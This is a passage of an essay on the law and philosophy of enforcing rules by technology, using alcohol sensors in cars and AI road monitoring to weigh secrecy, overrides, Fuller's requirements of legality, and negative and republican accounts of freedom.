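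Brownsword now takes seriously an idea close to one that, in 2006, he thought unlikely to appeal. He suggests that a community might keep rules and human officials for its core crimes instead of preventing those crimes by technology. Officials could then apply the rules flexibly where the penalties are severe, and people would keep an important area for moral development. He admits that this may seem counter-intuitive. It would be hard to explain to a murder victim's family why available technology had not been used to prevent the murder.

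He proposes conditions for communities that do choose technological management. The public should debate it openly beforehand, and a block should not restrict people more than the equivalent rule would. A community might also want people to be able to take over a driverless car in an emergency, or to appeal to a human against an automated decision.

Brownsword also argues, drawing on the requirements of legality set out by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, that regulators must not trick or trap people, and should therefore tell them that technological management is in operation. A town that secretly put alcohol sensors in its cars would break this condition, but it might satisfy it by announcing the sensors, even if the cars gave no reason for refusing to start.

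### Lucy's argument about agency

Brownsword is mainly concerned with moral choice, while Lucy is concerned with agency, which includes much more. Lucy describes agents as knowing something about the world, thinking about how to act in it, and having some control over what they do. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket is exercising agency, even though nothing moral is at stake.

Lucy imagines a country that replaces most of its private law with technology. Private law covers dealings between individuals, such as contracts, ownership and compensation for injuries. Digital contracts execute automatically, and virtual fences keep people off other people's property. Self-driving cars never crash, and AI surgeons never make careless mistakes. A secure digital register settles who owns what. Lucy thinks people would have less agency if everything else stayed the same. They would no longer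 decide whether to keep a contract or how carefully to drive, and they could challenge an entry in the register only if its designers had provided a way.

One reply is that people freed from paperwork and driving would use their agency elsewhere. They could spend their time as Karl Marx once imagined, hunting in the morning and criticising after dinner. Lucy agrees that this would be an improvement if anyone could guarantee it, but he doubts that it will happen, because the companies developing the technology have so far shown little or no respect for their users' agency or privacy. His worry about those companies is reasonable, but it does not show that technological management must reduce agency overall, since someone who no longer has to drive home from work can read a novel on the way.

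Another reply is that the machines would gain whatever agency people lost, so the total would stay the same. Lucy accepts that his undemanding definition of agency covers some automated systems, since they observe their surroundings and act on what they observe. But he argues that moving agency from people to machines can be a moral loss even if the total does not change. Machines are tools and matter because they are useful to us, while people, and quite possibly many animals, matter for their own sake.

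Both replies assume that agency can be counted. Lucy argues that it can, adapting a method the philosopher Ian Carter developed for measuring freedom. In one of Lucy's examples, I can walk down a street, take a glass of orange juice from someone's premises, drink it and walk away. You can do the walking, but a virtual fence stops you from taking the juice, so I have one more opportunity for agency than you do.

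The example also shows a difficulty with his position, because my extra opportunity is an opportunity to steal. Lucy himself points out that much of the agency people would lose seems to consist of chances to do "bad stuff", and that it is not clear why anyone should miss them. He answers that the loss matters if agency has value whatever people do with it, but acknowledges that he has said relatively little about why it would.

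His thought experiment supports a better answer, which is that using technology to make people keep their agreements can also stop them from being generous. A self-executing contract stops the tenant from cheating his landlord, but it may also stop the landlord from letting him pay late after a death in the family. An alcohol sensor does much less damage of this kind, because people rarely have a good reason to drive drunk.

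### Whether autonomy needs evil options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz answers people who regret the loss of bad options. He describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives, who need certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. But only acceptable options make autonomy valuable. Raz argues that choosing a murder autonomously makes it no better, and if anything makes it worse. Someone who has many good lives to choose from gains nothing of value from also being able to choose an evil one.

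A drunk man whose car will not start can still call a taxi, walk home or sleep on a friend's sofa. On Raz's view, the man has lost nothing that made his autonomy worth having. Raz is more worried about imprisonment, because it takes away nearly all of a person's options, good and bad. A well-designed block removes only the bad option, so his argument gives some support to preventing crimes instead of punishing people for them.

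The weak point is the phrase "well-designed", because a sensor measures alcohol, not whether a particular journey would be wrong. When it stops the father with the injured child, it may remove his best option. Raz's argument justifies removing evil options, but it does not show that a machine can identify them.

Brownsword could also accept everything Raz says about autonomy and still object. He values moral virtue, and he thinks people cannot develop it unless they can do real wrong. This objection is plausible for a society in which nobody can do anything wrong, but much less so for a single device. A man who cannot drive home drunk can still lie to his wife or refuse to pay the taxi driver, so he has plenty of other chances to develop his character. Most people also learn that killing is wrong without being seriously tempted to kill. The case for leaving people able to do wrong is therefore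 much stronger against many blocks taken together than against any one block that saves lives.

### Choosing well behind a locked door

Raz argues that people do not need evil options. A case in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) suggests that they can choose well even without a real alternative, if they believe they have one. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes up with a person he has longed to see and gladly stays, not knowing that he cannot leave. Locke thinks the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go.

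The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar idea in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) to challenge the view, held by many philosophers, that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt imagines a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. Black watches Jones make up his mind and will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. He would then make Jones decide to do it, perhaps by manipulating his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt holds him fully responsible because Black played no part in what he did.

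Philosophers still argue about this case. Black needs some sign of what Jones will decide, and critics object that if Jones could have given a different sign, he had an alternative after all.

The alcohol sensor case avoids that dispute. Suppose the town has never announced its sensors, and a woman who has been drinking at a wedding decides to take a taxi because she might kill someone on the way home. She does not know that her car would not have started. Unlike Black, the sensor would not have changed her mind, so she could still have decided to drive, walked to her car and tried to start it. She therefore made a real decision for the right reason.

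If the town had announced the sensors, she would have had to take a taxi whether or not she cared about other people. If she had known that an AI was watching every road, she might have taken one out of fear. Brownsword's argument about the Ring of Gyges therefore implies, awkwardly, that the secret sensor leaves the most room for her conscience of these three arrangements. Yet he later rules out secrecy, saying that regulators must tell people about technological management. Openness allows people to plan and to object, but it also gives them a reason to obey that has nothing to do with morality.

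Locke's example shows the limit of this defence of secrecy, because the man who stays in the room voluntarily is still locked in. Lucy quotes Frankfurt's later remark that taking away someone's freedom of action does not necessarily undermine the freedom of his will. The secret sensor removes something the woman at the wedding could otherwise have done, but it leaves her will alone. People who object to techno-regulation because it destroys moral choice therefore have less reason to object to the secret sensor than to an announced one, but people who object because it reduces freedom have at least as much reason to object to the secret one.

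The defence also applies only to people who choose well. A drunk man who tries to drive home has chosen badly and deserves blame, even if nobody gets hurt. He deserves no credit for walking home if he does so only because his car would not start. If the car displays the reason, he might feel ashamed and behave differently next time, although data on drivers whose alcohol locks have been removed is a better guide to that than philosophy. If he thinks the battery is flat, he has no reason to reconsider his behaviour. Drivers will also discover the hidden sensor once enough of them have compared their experiences.

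Locke and Frankfurt each describe one person making one decision, which is only the last of Brownsword's three layers of moral choice. Secrecy does the most damage to the layer where people decide together what the standards should be. The woman at the wedding can act on her conscience, but she cannot argue that the limit is too low, ask how often the sensors stop sober drivers, or vote against using the same technology for something else.

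## Rules that cannot be disobeyed, disputed or seen

People argue about laws in meetings and at elections, and sometimes by breaking them. Rich gives several American examples. Civil-rights activists held sit-ins in alleged violation of trespass laws, and opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards, which was a federal crime. Breaking the law was part of their message. Others got laws struck down by challenging their convictions under them. Mildred and Richard Loving ended Virginia's ban on interracial marriage this way, and defendants in Texas did the same to laws against burning the flag and against private homosexual conduct.

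People cannot choose to disobey a rule when technology blocks the forbidden action. Lessig's *The Constitution of Code* (1997) compares software with the natural world. A brick wall stops people from seeing through it without any threat of punishment, and he thinks code constrains most people in the same way. Lessig calls code "a kind of naturalized politics" because people can stop noticing that it reflects a political decision.

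In *The right to break the law?*, Bart Custers (2023) argues that enforcing rules through technology harms the law itself. Technology can do this far more thoroughly than police officers can, but it can also bypass legislators and courts and leave hardly any room for civil disobedience. People then have fewer ways to challenge a rule, and the legal system may stop developing.

Disobedience has clearly mattered, but people can also challenge a law in court without breaking it. In *Perez v. Sharp* (1948), the California Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on interracial marriage after a couple took legal action against an official who had refused them a licence. The couple had broken no law, but they knew that someone had refused them and why.

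Hardly anyone would protest against drunk-driving laws by driving drunk, so an alcohol sensor that does nothing else takes away little opportunity for civil disobedience. But a car that can refuse to start for a drunk driver could, after a software update, refuse to start for people on their way to a demonstration. People who install technology to enforce a good law also need to consider what laws a later government might use it to enforce.

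### When breaking the law does good

Some lawbreaking does good even when the law is just. One example is the father driving an injured child to hospital, and Rich adds a captain who enters an embargoed port in a storm. Prosecutors usually don't charge such people, or the courts accept a defence of necessity. Both solutions require somebody to judge the act afterwards, which is impossible if a block has prevented it. Rich therefore thinks a block needs some exception for emergencies its designers can anticipate, but he warns that people will abuse any exception. If an emergency button starts the car, a drunk man can press it just to get home.

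*Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (Rosenthal, 2011) examines two objections that Rich identifies to building law enforcement into digital devices: "overenforcement" and "stasis".

Overenforcement means applying a law more strictly than is good for society. Suppose a town's speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour, but its police ignore anyone driving below 55. If cars begin to enforce the limit exactly, drivers face a stricter law that nobody voted for. Thomas (2024) argues more broadly that too much enforcement can impede progress and belittle citizens. Blocks can also enforce standards that no legislature has approved. Rosenthal mentions that Apple designed the iPhone so that the company could remove applications from customers' devices, and that it used this power against sexually suggestive ones in early 2010.

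The town could solve its problem by raising the limit to 55, but it would have to notice the problem first. Through arrests and trials, the public sees what a law does to people and has an occasion to complain. A block leads to no arrests or trials, so the result may be stasis, in which a bad rule survives because nobody sees it at work.

Rules enforced by design can still change. Public anger at the American seatbelt lock of the 1970s led Congress to forbid the Department of Transportation from requiring it. The lock was obvious and affected every driver, so it caused more debate than many laws that punish a few people. The risk that a rule stays fixed is greater when it affects few people or when those affected don't recognise it.

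### How software differs from a wall

Lessig treats software as a kind of architecture, but Grimmelmann (2005) argues in *Regulation by Software* that it is a separate way of regulating people. Three properties define it, he says: it is automated, because it runs without human help once written; immediate, because it prevents an act instead of punishing it later; and plastic, because a programmer can turn almost any precise instruction into a working rule.

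Walls are also automated and immediate, but they are crude. Grimmelmann imagines a virtual drinks machine that checks a customer's whole history and sells to him only if he has never hit or shaken another machine, a rule no architect could enforce with walls.

This flexibility has limits. Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle the result in advance, from standards such as "drive with reasonable care", which leave somebody to judge each case. Grimmelmann argues that software can apply only rules. A defendant in court can plead special circumstances the legislature never considered, but software responds only to facts its programmer thought relevant. If the programmer later changes her mind, she can help only the next person. In *The Death of Law*, Lucy predicts that technological management will displace modern law's distinctive way of judging people, which includes accepting a limited range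 of excuses.

Grimmelmann also points out that a precise rule can be impossible to understand. Deep Blue, the chess computer, followed its program exactly, but its programmers could not explain why it chose a particular move. Even a simple rule can be unclear to users, because they see only whether the software allows each act. If an alcohol sensor misread one group of drivers more often than others, an individual driver would probably not notice.

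People can also often ignore the law. Whalers once had their own customs for deciding which ship owned a whale, and courts intervened only when somebody complained. Software intervenes whether or not anyone wants it to. It can also fail suddenly. One bad update could immobilise every car in a town, whereas a careless police officer stops drivers one at a time.

Grimmelmann was writing when computers could not hold a sustained conversation with users. An AI now can, and a town could let one hear the father's plea that his child is injured. This would answer part of the objection about rules. But drivers would find it harder to predict which pleas the AI would accept, and some drunk drivers would lie about having an injured child.

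### What people should be able to do with code

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt studies what happens when governments and companies write rules as computer programs. In *Code-driven Law*, she uses the title phrase for legal norms or policies written in code. According to Ződi and Bódig (2025) in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, she thinks the change from text to code matters because code takes effect without lawyers and courts first arguing about what it means. They have to argue about written law because people can read it in different ways.

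Hildebrandt also distinguishes the rule of law from rule *by* law, in which whoever makes or applies the rules uses them as an instrument. Her solution, "legal protection by design", includes designing the technology so that people can contest decisions. With the alcohol sensor, a driver might be able to dispute a reading or ask a court whether the town had the power to require the device.

A defender of the sensor could reply that these standards do not apply, because the sensor is not law. Ződi and Bódig, like Brownsword, hold that a measure sets out what people ought to do only if they can still fail to comply.

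In *Digisprudence*, Laurence Diver (2019) accepts that code is not law, but argues that anyone who designs limits on other people's behaviour should still meet standards similar to those that make law legitimate. Otherwise a town could escape the restraints on lawmaking by using engineers instead of legislators. Diver worries particularly about legalism, the habit of following rules whatever their quality and without asking who made them or why. He thinks code produces an especially strong form of it, because companies write the code in private and users have to follow it.

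Diver describes his solution in terms of *affordances*, a designer's word for what an object allows its user to do. The most important is contestability, the ability to challenge the code, including in court. Users should also be able to find out where the code came from, what it is for and how it works. The code should give them some choice and enough time to understand what is happening. The designer should be able to oversee the code and fix it. Diver wants these features in place before anyone uses the product.

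Most of them are compatible with an alcohol sensor, but choice and delay are harder to fit. A sensor that a drunk driver can override no longer blocks him, and one that waits while he reads an explanation must keep the car off in the meantime. Delay would be easier to allow when the town changes the limit, because it could publish the new limit a month before the cars began to apply it, with little loss of safety.

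### Fuller's eight requirements

Diver draws partly on Fuller, who set out eight requirements of legality in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Fuller introduces them through an imaginary king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight different ways. The requirements concern how a government makes and applies rules, and leave much of the rules' content open. They can be tested on the purest form of silent prevention, an alcohol sensor that the town has never announced, in a car that won't start and displays no explanation.

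1. There must be general rules and not just one-off decisions. The sensor meets this requirement because it applies one limit to every driver. An AI that judged each driver without following any rule would not.
2. The government must publish its rules. The sensor fails, because the town has told nobody about it.
3. Rules should govern future conduct and not reach back to past acts. This does not apply, because the sensor punishes nobody for anything.
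4. People must be able to understand the rules. The sensor fails. Its programmer may know the limit exactly, but a driver cannot understand a rule he has never seen.
5. Rules must not contradict one another. The sensor normally meets this requirement. There would be a conflict if a by-law required a man to drive his car away before a street market opened and the sensor kept him from doing so.
6. Rules must not demand the impossible. This does not apply, because the sensor demands nothing. It makes disobedience impossible, while Fuller was concerned with rules that make obedience impossible.
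7. Rules must not change so often that people cannot rely on them. A sensor with a permanent limit meets this requirement, but one that the manufacturer adjusts every week does not.
8. Officials must act in accordance with the rules they have announced. The town fails. Its published law tells people that they will face a trial if they drive drunk, while its actual policy is to stop their cars from starting.

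Announcing the sensor and its limit would fix the failures of publication and clarity. It would only partly solve the last problem, because a driver whose car gives no reason cannot check whether the town is keeping to the announced limit.

Besides helping people to obey laws, publication lets the public criticise them and check whether officials are following them, as Fuller argues. Both of these reasons apply to the sensor, even though its rule works without being published. They apply equally to a hidden AI that watches the roads, so a town cannot meet Fuller's objection by watching instead of blocking.

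### Why secrecy is a separate wrong

People cannot disobey a visible block, but they can campaign against it. If the block is hidden, they cannot do that either. Lessig worried that governments would use code to hide their part in regulation, and he demanded that the effects of regulation by code be at least as apparent as those of legal regulation. In one of his examples of hidden regulation, which involved no computers, the American government required federally funded clinics to tell patients that abortion was not an appropriate method of family planning. Patients were likely to take this as their doctor's advice rather than a message from the government.

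Lee Tien is a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation. In *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Tien imagines a neighbourhood where drug dealers use public payphones because nobody can trace the calls to their homes. Somebody removes the phones. The dealers can go elsewhere or buy disposable mobiles, but everybody else loses the phones too. A visitor who cannot find a payphone may be annoyed without suspecting that anybody meant to control his behaviour.

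To object, the visitor would first have to realise that somebody had made a decision. He would then have to find out whether the government or the phone company had made it, and what it was meant to achieve. Tien cites research on legal disputes suggesting that people must see an event as an injury before they can believe they have a claim. He suggests that for years most Americans saw a kerb without a ramp as just a kerb, though people in wheelchairs probably saw it differently.

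Governments sometimes have reason to encourage this kind of confusion. A 1994 American law required telephone companies to build networks that the authorities could tap. In a later petition, the FBI and other agencies argued that companies should not be allowed to describe a charge for compliance costs as a government mandate. Customers would have paid for the policy without learning from their bills who was responsible for it.

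Hidden design can also weaken people's right to object. When the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected calls from phone booths, it pointed out that the caller had closed the door behind him. Tien asks what would have happened if the government had persuaded phone companies to remove the doors. People would have expected less privacy, and the courts might then have protected less of it.

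Katyal, who favours designing against crime, thinks critics exaggerate the problem of transparency. Police already use informants and undercover officers, and he doubts that regulation through software would be any less open. Tien concedes that much ordinary law is obscure too, since few people know about farm subsidies or tax breaks. But a farmer who wonders about subsidies can look them up, whereas a driver who thinks his battery is flat has no reason to look for a rule. Rich agrees with Tien that people may not know to complain about a lost option, or may not realise that the government removed it, so the law may never catch up with what society thinks is right.

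Immanuel Kant offers a test for telling harmless silence from wrongful secrecy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argues that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle is incompatible with publicity. A town that merely neglected to mention an alcohol sensor might pass, since the sensor works as well after an announcement, but a town that hides it because drivers would vote against it fails. Kant adds that passing the test does not make a policy just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything.

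The American philosopher John Rawls asks for more than rules the government *could* announce. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he says that people living under an institution should know what its rules require of them and of others, and should know that the others know this too. He is writing about a society's main institutions, not individual devices, so his condition counts most clearly against a government that relies on secret blocks as a general policy. But a single secret sensor also has the defect he wants to avoid, because drivers live under a rule they cannot discuss with one another.

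### Announcing the rule and announcing each block

A general announcement answers many of these objections, because people can campaign to change a policy they know about. If the town also publishes how often cars are blocked from starting and how often the sensors are wrong, voters can judge the results without learning about any individual driver.

A general announcement does not help a driver dispute a false reading, so the car should also tell him when it has detected alcohol. Experiments on disclosure can measure how people react to such a message, but they cannot show whether people are entitled to it.

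Some blocks are harder to explain safely. Rich suggests that databases of purchases could be used to stop people from buying the ingredients for explosives. If the shop told a bomb-maker which purchase had triggered the refusal, he could evade the check next time. AI services that block requests without saying so raise a similar problem. But a shop can say that a safety rule stopped the sale, and explain how to ask for a review, without revealing the trigger. The need to keep some details secret rarely justifies pretending there was no block.

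### What the remedies cost

Telling people they have been blocked reduces protection only a little when the rule is simple, as it is with alcohol, but more when it helps them evade the block. It also makes a failed attempt harder to interpret. Rich points out that innocent people who know about a block may rely on it to keep them within the law. A woman who has had two glasses of wine might try to start her car to find out whether she is over the limit. The police would be wrong to treat a record of her attempt as proof that she meant to drive drunk.

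The father with the injured child needs an override, because notice does not help him. If he can start the car and explain himself afterwards, he can get his child to hospital, and a court can judge the emergency as it would under ordinary law. Overrides also help against overenforcement and stasis, because if people often used them for good reasons, the town would learn that its rule was too strict. They leave some room for civil disobedience as well. Martin Luther King argued that people who break an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty, which they can do if the override records their names.

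Drunk drivers can use the override too, and they are poor judges of whether they have a good reason. An override turns the block back into a rule that people can break, so the town has to rely on detecting and punishing those who abuse it. The record is also a form of surveillance, though it covers only people who use the override. The town could limit the danger by capping the car's speed or alerting the police, but there would still be some deaths that a complete block would have prevented.

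An appeal to a human being would help drivers whom the sensor has misread. It would also give the public reasoned decisions to discuss, as ordinary courts do and software does not. But an appeal that takes a week is useless in an emergency. The town could instead employ people to answer calls at any hour and unlock cars. This would protect other road users better than an override that the driver controls, but it would be expensive, and the driver would again depend on an official's judgement or mood. Some callers would also persuade the official to make a mistake.

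Expiry dates address stasis most directly. If permission to use the sensors ended after five years, the legislature would have to look at the evidence and vote again, and opponents would not need to get anyone arrested to force a debate. But a deadlocked legislature might let a useful block lapse, and people could die before it was restored. Carmakers might also be reluctant to invest in equipment that could soon be unnecessary. If the town had never told the public about the sensors, people could not take part in the decision to renew the permission.

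## Which arrangement leaves people freer

A secret rule can be unfair to drivers, but its secrecy doesn't determine how much it takes away from them. Comparing how much freedom each arrangement takes away requires a definition of freedom. The most common starting point is *negative freedom*, which people have to the extent that others do not prevent them from acting. The political philosophers Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a strict version, in which someone is unfree to do something only if another person has made it impossible. It doesn't matter whether she wants to do it, or whether the other person meant to stop her.

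Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, illustrates how strict this view of freedom is with a neighbour's garden. If the neighbour builds a wall that Carter cannot climb, Carter is unfree to enter. If Carter could climb it with great effort, he is free to enter, although doing so would be unpleasant. He is even free to enter if the neighbour opens a door in the wall and threatens to kill him for using it.

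Carter defends this surprising conclusion by comparing threats with offers. Offering a driver $10,000 to leave a parking space empty would normally work much better than threatening her with a $10 fine. Both change what she prefers to do. If the threat took away her freedom to park there, the offer would too, but few liberals think that offering people money makes them less free.

### Threats and combinations

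On this view, a law against drunk driving seems to reduce nobody's freedom until the police make an arrest. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett, 2022) reports that Steiner accepts this and denies that threats reduce liberty at all. Carter and Kramer disagree, using an argument that the philosopher J. P. Day also made. A mugger who threatens to stab you unless you hand over your wallet leaves you free to keep it, but not to keep it and then do things that a stabbing would prevent, such as walking home.

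Carter therefore looks at which actions a person can perform together, and how likely someone would be to stop her if she tried. Preventing an act removes every combination of actions that contains it, whereas a threat removes only some of them. Lucy's measure of agency adapts this method.

### Eight combinations

Suppose a woman has three yes-or-no choices: whether to drink tonight, whether to drive herself home, and whether to travel next week. These give her 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and with no restrictions she can carry out any of them.

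If the town allows only cars without steering wheels, she cannot drive home, drunk or sober. That removes four of the eight combinations, including two innocent ones in which she drives home sober.

An alcohol sensor removes only the two combinations in which she both drinks and drives, one in which she travels next week and one in which she doesn't, so six of the eight remain. An AI that watches the roads and never fails also leaves six, because she can set off drunk but the AI will stop the car before she gets home.

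Now suppose the town relies on punishment, and a court is certain to jail her if she drives drunk. She can still drink and drive home, but then she cannot travel next week, so she loses one of the eight combinations.

Real enforcement is less reliable. If the AI catches half of all drunk drivers, she has an even chance of completing each of the two combinations that a fully reliable AI would remove, so the expected number of combinations she can complete is 6 + ½ + ½ = 7. If the police catch half, the expected number is 7 + ½ = 7.5.

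| Arrangement | What she loses if it always works | Combinations left | Expected number left if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain barrier | All driving | 4 | Does not apply, because it detects nothing |
| Conditional block | Driving after drinking | 6 | 7 |
| Watch and stop | Driving after drinking | 6 | 7 |
| Detect and punish | Driving after drinking and then travelling | 7 | 7.5 |

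The plain barrier needs no sensor, but it reduces her freedom the most. A sensor's mistakes reduce it too. If the sensor wrongly stops one sober driver in a hundred, each of the two combinations in which she drives sober loses a hundredth of its value, and the total falls from 6 to 5.98. A sensor that stopped every sober driver would leave her no freer than the barrier does.

Punishment looks mild partly because the list of choices is so short. If the list included a trip in each of the next three weeks instead of just one, there would be 32 combinations. The sensor would leave 24 of them open, and a jail sentence covering all three weeks would leave 25. A very long jail sentence that is certain to be imposed therefore restricts people almost as much as prevention does.

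How much a fine reduces her freedom depends on how much money she has. Carter points out that money affects negative freedom, because airline staff will stop anyone who tries to board a plane without paying. If the fine is as much as next week's ticket, a cleaner who cannot afford both loses the same combination that jail would have taken, while a banker who can afford both keeps all eight combinations.

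These numbers apply to the woman's position before she decides what to do. If she then drives drunk and is jailed, she cannot travel the following week, whereas she still can if a sensor stops her car. Punishment leaves people freer beforehand but offenders much less free afterwards, so the total freedom lost to it depends on how many people offend.

The numbers also leave out everyone else on the road. On the strict negative view, people can reduce one another's freedom by accident, so a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian takes away every option she had. A full comparison would have to count her lost freedom, and counting it could easily favour prevention.

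### Why blocking and watching come out equal

The perfect sensor and the perfect watcher score the same because, for Carter, a person is already unfree to do something if someone else would make it impossible as soon as she tried. An obstacle that will arrive in time therefore counts the same as one that is already there. An AI that lets her drive a hundred metres before stopping her leaves her one small option that the sensor removes, but an AI that cut the engine at the kerb would remove that option too.

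Keeping either system secret usually makes no difference to the number. Carter distinguishes between not knowing *that* you have an option and not knowing *how* to use it. Garnett quotes Kramer's example of Kathy, whose kidnapper puts her in a shed and forgets to lock the door. She never tries the handle because she believes the door is locked, but Kramer says she is free to leave. Carter discusses another of Kramer's examples, in which a prisoner can get out only by typing 200 digits in the right order. She does not know the code, so she is unfree to leave.

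A driver who wrongly believes that her car contains a sensor is like Kathy, and keeps all eight combinations. But a secret sensor can leave a driver less free than an announced one if the secrecy hides something she needs to know. Suppose a sensor misreads a sober woman as drunk, and she could restart the car by asking for a second test. If the town has never told anyone about the sensor, she won't know to ask for the test, so she won't know how to get home in her own car.

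Apart from such cases, any difference between the silent block and the watcher must lie in something other than the number of options, and that may be fear. Garnett imagines that someone implants a chip in a man's heart and can kill him by pressing a button. The man obeys every order for five years. Then the chip breaks without anyone noticing, and he obeys for another five. Nothing prevents him from refusing in the second period, so the strict negative view treats him as free. Garnett finds this implausible because the man is as much under someone else's control as before. Garnett concludes that freedom requires the absence of both prevention and coercion, and that these two absences are separate goods.

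Carter would describe the case differently. He distinguishes the *freedom to act* from *acting freely*. His example is a remark by Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, that anyone was free to write what he liked if he was not afraid of the concentration camp. Carter replies that frightened writers were also free to write until they were arrested, but they did not freely choose to keep quiet.

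Whichever description is better, a watcher that everyone knows about causes fear that a secret sensor does not, but a secret watcher doesn't cause that fear either.

Being watched does not in itself reduce the number of things a driver can do, but it does if somebody uses the recordings against her. If her employer could obtain them and dismiss anyone who drove to a union meeting, she could no longer both attend the meeting and keep her job.

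### Objections to counting

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to try to measure freedom. Lucy quotes Ronald Dworkin, who found the idea of measuring liberty like a commodity "bizarre", and Charles Taylor, who called a quantitative conception of freedom "a non-starter".

One difficulty is that the numbers depend on how one divides up the actions. Carter's method avoids the crudest double counting by treating different descriptions of one bodily movement as a single action. Pressing the starter button, starting the car and breaking the law can all be the same movement. But suppose there are two roads home. The woman now has three driving options, including not driving, and twelve combinations in all. The barrier leaves four of them, the perfect sensor eight and certain jail ten. The share of her combinations that the barrier leaves has fallen from a half to a third.

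Dividing the actions more finely cannot reverse the order, however, because the sensor removes everything that certain jail removes and more, and the barrier removes everything that the sensor removes and more. The order is less secure when the arrangements fail at different rates. A watcher that catches half of all drunk drivers leaves seven of the original eight combinations, and so does a court that catches all of them. A woman who cares a great deal about next week's trip might reasonably prefer the watcher.

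A more serious objection is that some options matter much more than others. Carter himself says it can be rational to prefer six decent brands of toothpaste to sixty-six, and he doubts that anyone would say the same about freedom of worship. Perhaps each combination should therefore have a weight that reflects its value.

If Raz is right that evil options add nothing to a good life, the two combinations with drunk driving should have zero weight. The perfect sensor, the perfect watcher and certain jail would then not reduce the woman's freedom, but the barrier would still take away two of the six combinations that matter. John Locke seems to have thought about liberty this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) quotes his remark that a restraint hardly deserves to be called confinement if it "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices".

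The weighted result fits what most people would say about an alcohol sensor, but whoever sets the weights also decides the answer. A government that gave no weight to attending demonstrations could close the roads leading to them and report that nobody had lost any freedom. And if the weights alone determine the result, it would be clearer to discuss which options are valuable than how much freedom people have. Carter prefers to establish who is free to do what before arguing about how much it matters.

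Carter also gives a reason for counting options that look worthless. People cannot predict what they will want or need, so having options is useful even when nobody can say which will turn out to be important. He calls this the *non-specific value* of freedom. The father with the injured child might have given drunk driving a weight of zero until that night, though an override would deal with most such cases.

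### Power that nobody uses

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can be unfree even if nobody would actually stop them from doing what they want. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave may have many options, but he has them only because his master lets him. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces his view to the Romans, for whom being free meant not having a boss, however gentle.

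The republican theory of freedom holds that people are unfree when they suffer *domination*, which means being subject to a power of interference that they do not control. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that this tradition was always concerned mainly with whether a person is free, and less with whether a particular choice is.

Someone can also interfere with another person without dominating him. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only with 24 hours' notice. When he begs for the key that evening, she refuses. She is interfering with him, but on terms he set and can change.

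The two theories disagree most clearly about unused power. Suppose the town installs an AI that can disable any car but has not yet given it any rules. The woman has all eight combinations. As Moen explains, on the pure negative view, someone else's power to interfere does not by itself make a person unfree. But if the mayor can give the AI new instructions without anyone's agreement, the woman depends on his goodwill, and Pettit would say that he dominates her.

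Once the rules against drunk driving are switched on, Pettit's theory gives no general reason to prefer blocking to watching. An operator can tell the blocking AI to stop other cars from starting, or the watching AI to pull over other drivers, so both systems dominate the town's residents unless the residents control them.

A plain barrier can do better by this measure than it did in the count. Bollards across a street stop everyone, but they give nobody the power to decide later who may drive through. The cars without steering wheels do worse, because whoever controls their software can decide where they go and whom they carry.

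### What control would require

A kind operator is not enough to make people free, for the same reason that a kind master is not. This also applies to an AI that its makers have trained to stop only drunk drivers, if the people living under it cannot correct it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied this reasoning to friendly AI masters in general.

Republicans look to institutions for the solution, such as democratic control, the separation of powers and laws that force officials to serve interests that people themselves recognise. Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* discusses two requirements. The law must robustly protect individuals from interference, and the people must control the state that makes and applies the law, because otherwise the state will dominate them.

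In the town, residents would have to know that the AI exists and what it is allowed to stop. The operator could not use a software update to forbid a new kind of journey without public approval. Drivers could challenge the AI's decisions in a court that the operator did not control, and voters could have the AI switched off.

A completely secret AI could not meet these conditions, whether it blocked people's actions or watched them, because people cannot control a power they do not know about. But people could still agree to some secrecy. The residents could vote for an AI that does not explain individual decisions, and they could appoint inspectors to check its records. Similarly, the man with the alcohol cupboard could ask his friend not to tell him where she keeps the key.

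Carter and Kramer reply that counting the combinations of actions open to people can explain what is bad about domination. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the mayor will disable every car tonight. Each of the four combinations that include driving then counts as 0.9 instead of 1, so the expected number falls from 8 to 7.6. And if the mayor lets only his supporters drive, people can no longer both drive and criticise him. Republicans answer that even if a mayor were kind enough to reduce these probabilities almost to zero, people would still depend on his kindness. They say it matters whether he *could* interfere, not how likely he is to do so.

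That standard is very hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a stranger could always stab someone in the street. Republicans have responded that people are free if nobody can attack them with impunity, but some attacks would happen even if the police caught every attacker. *Preserving Republican Freedom* accepts that no protection can rule out interference, and asks for protections that make it as unlikely as possible in each situation where someone has the power to interfere. This brings probability back into the theory, but the mayor's good character still cannot replace legal protection.

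Another critic, Thomas Simpson, argues that the two republican requirements contradict each other, because a people powerful enough to control the state is also powerful enough to dominate any individual. In the town, a majority could vote to have the AI stop a minority from driving. Lovett and Pettit reply that a group dominates someone only if its members know one another's intentions and have an obvious way of acting together. A random collection of strangers doesn't meet these conditions, but voters choosing an AI's rules at an election may well do so. To be acceptable, the AI therefore needs both majority support in a vote and limits that the majority cannot easily remove.

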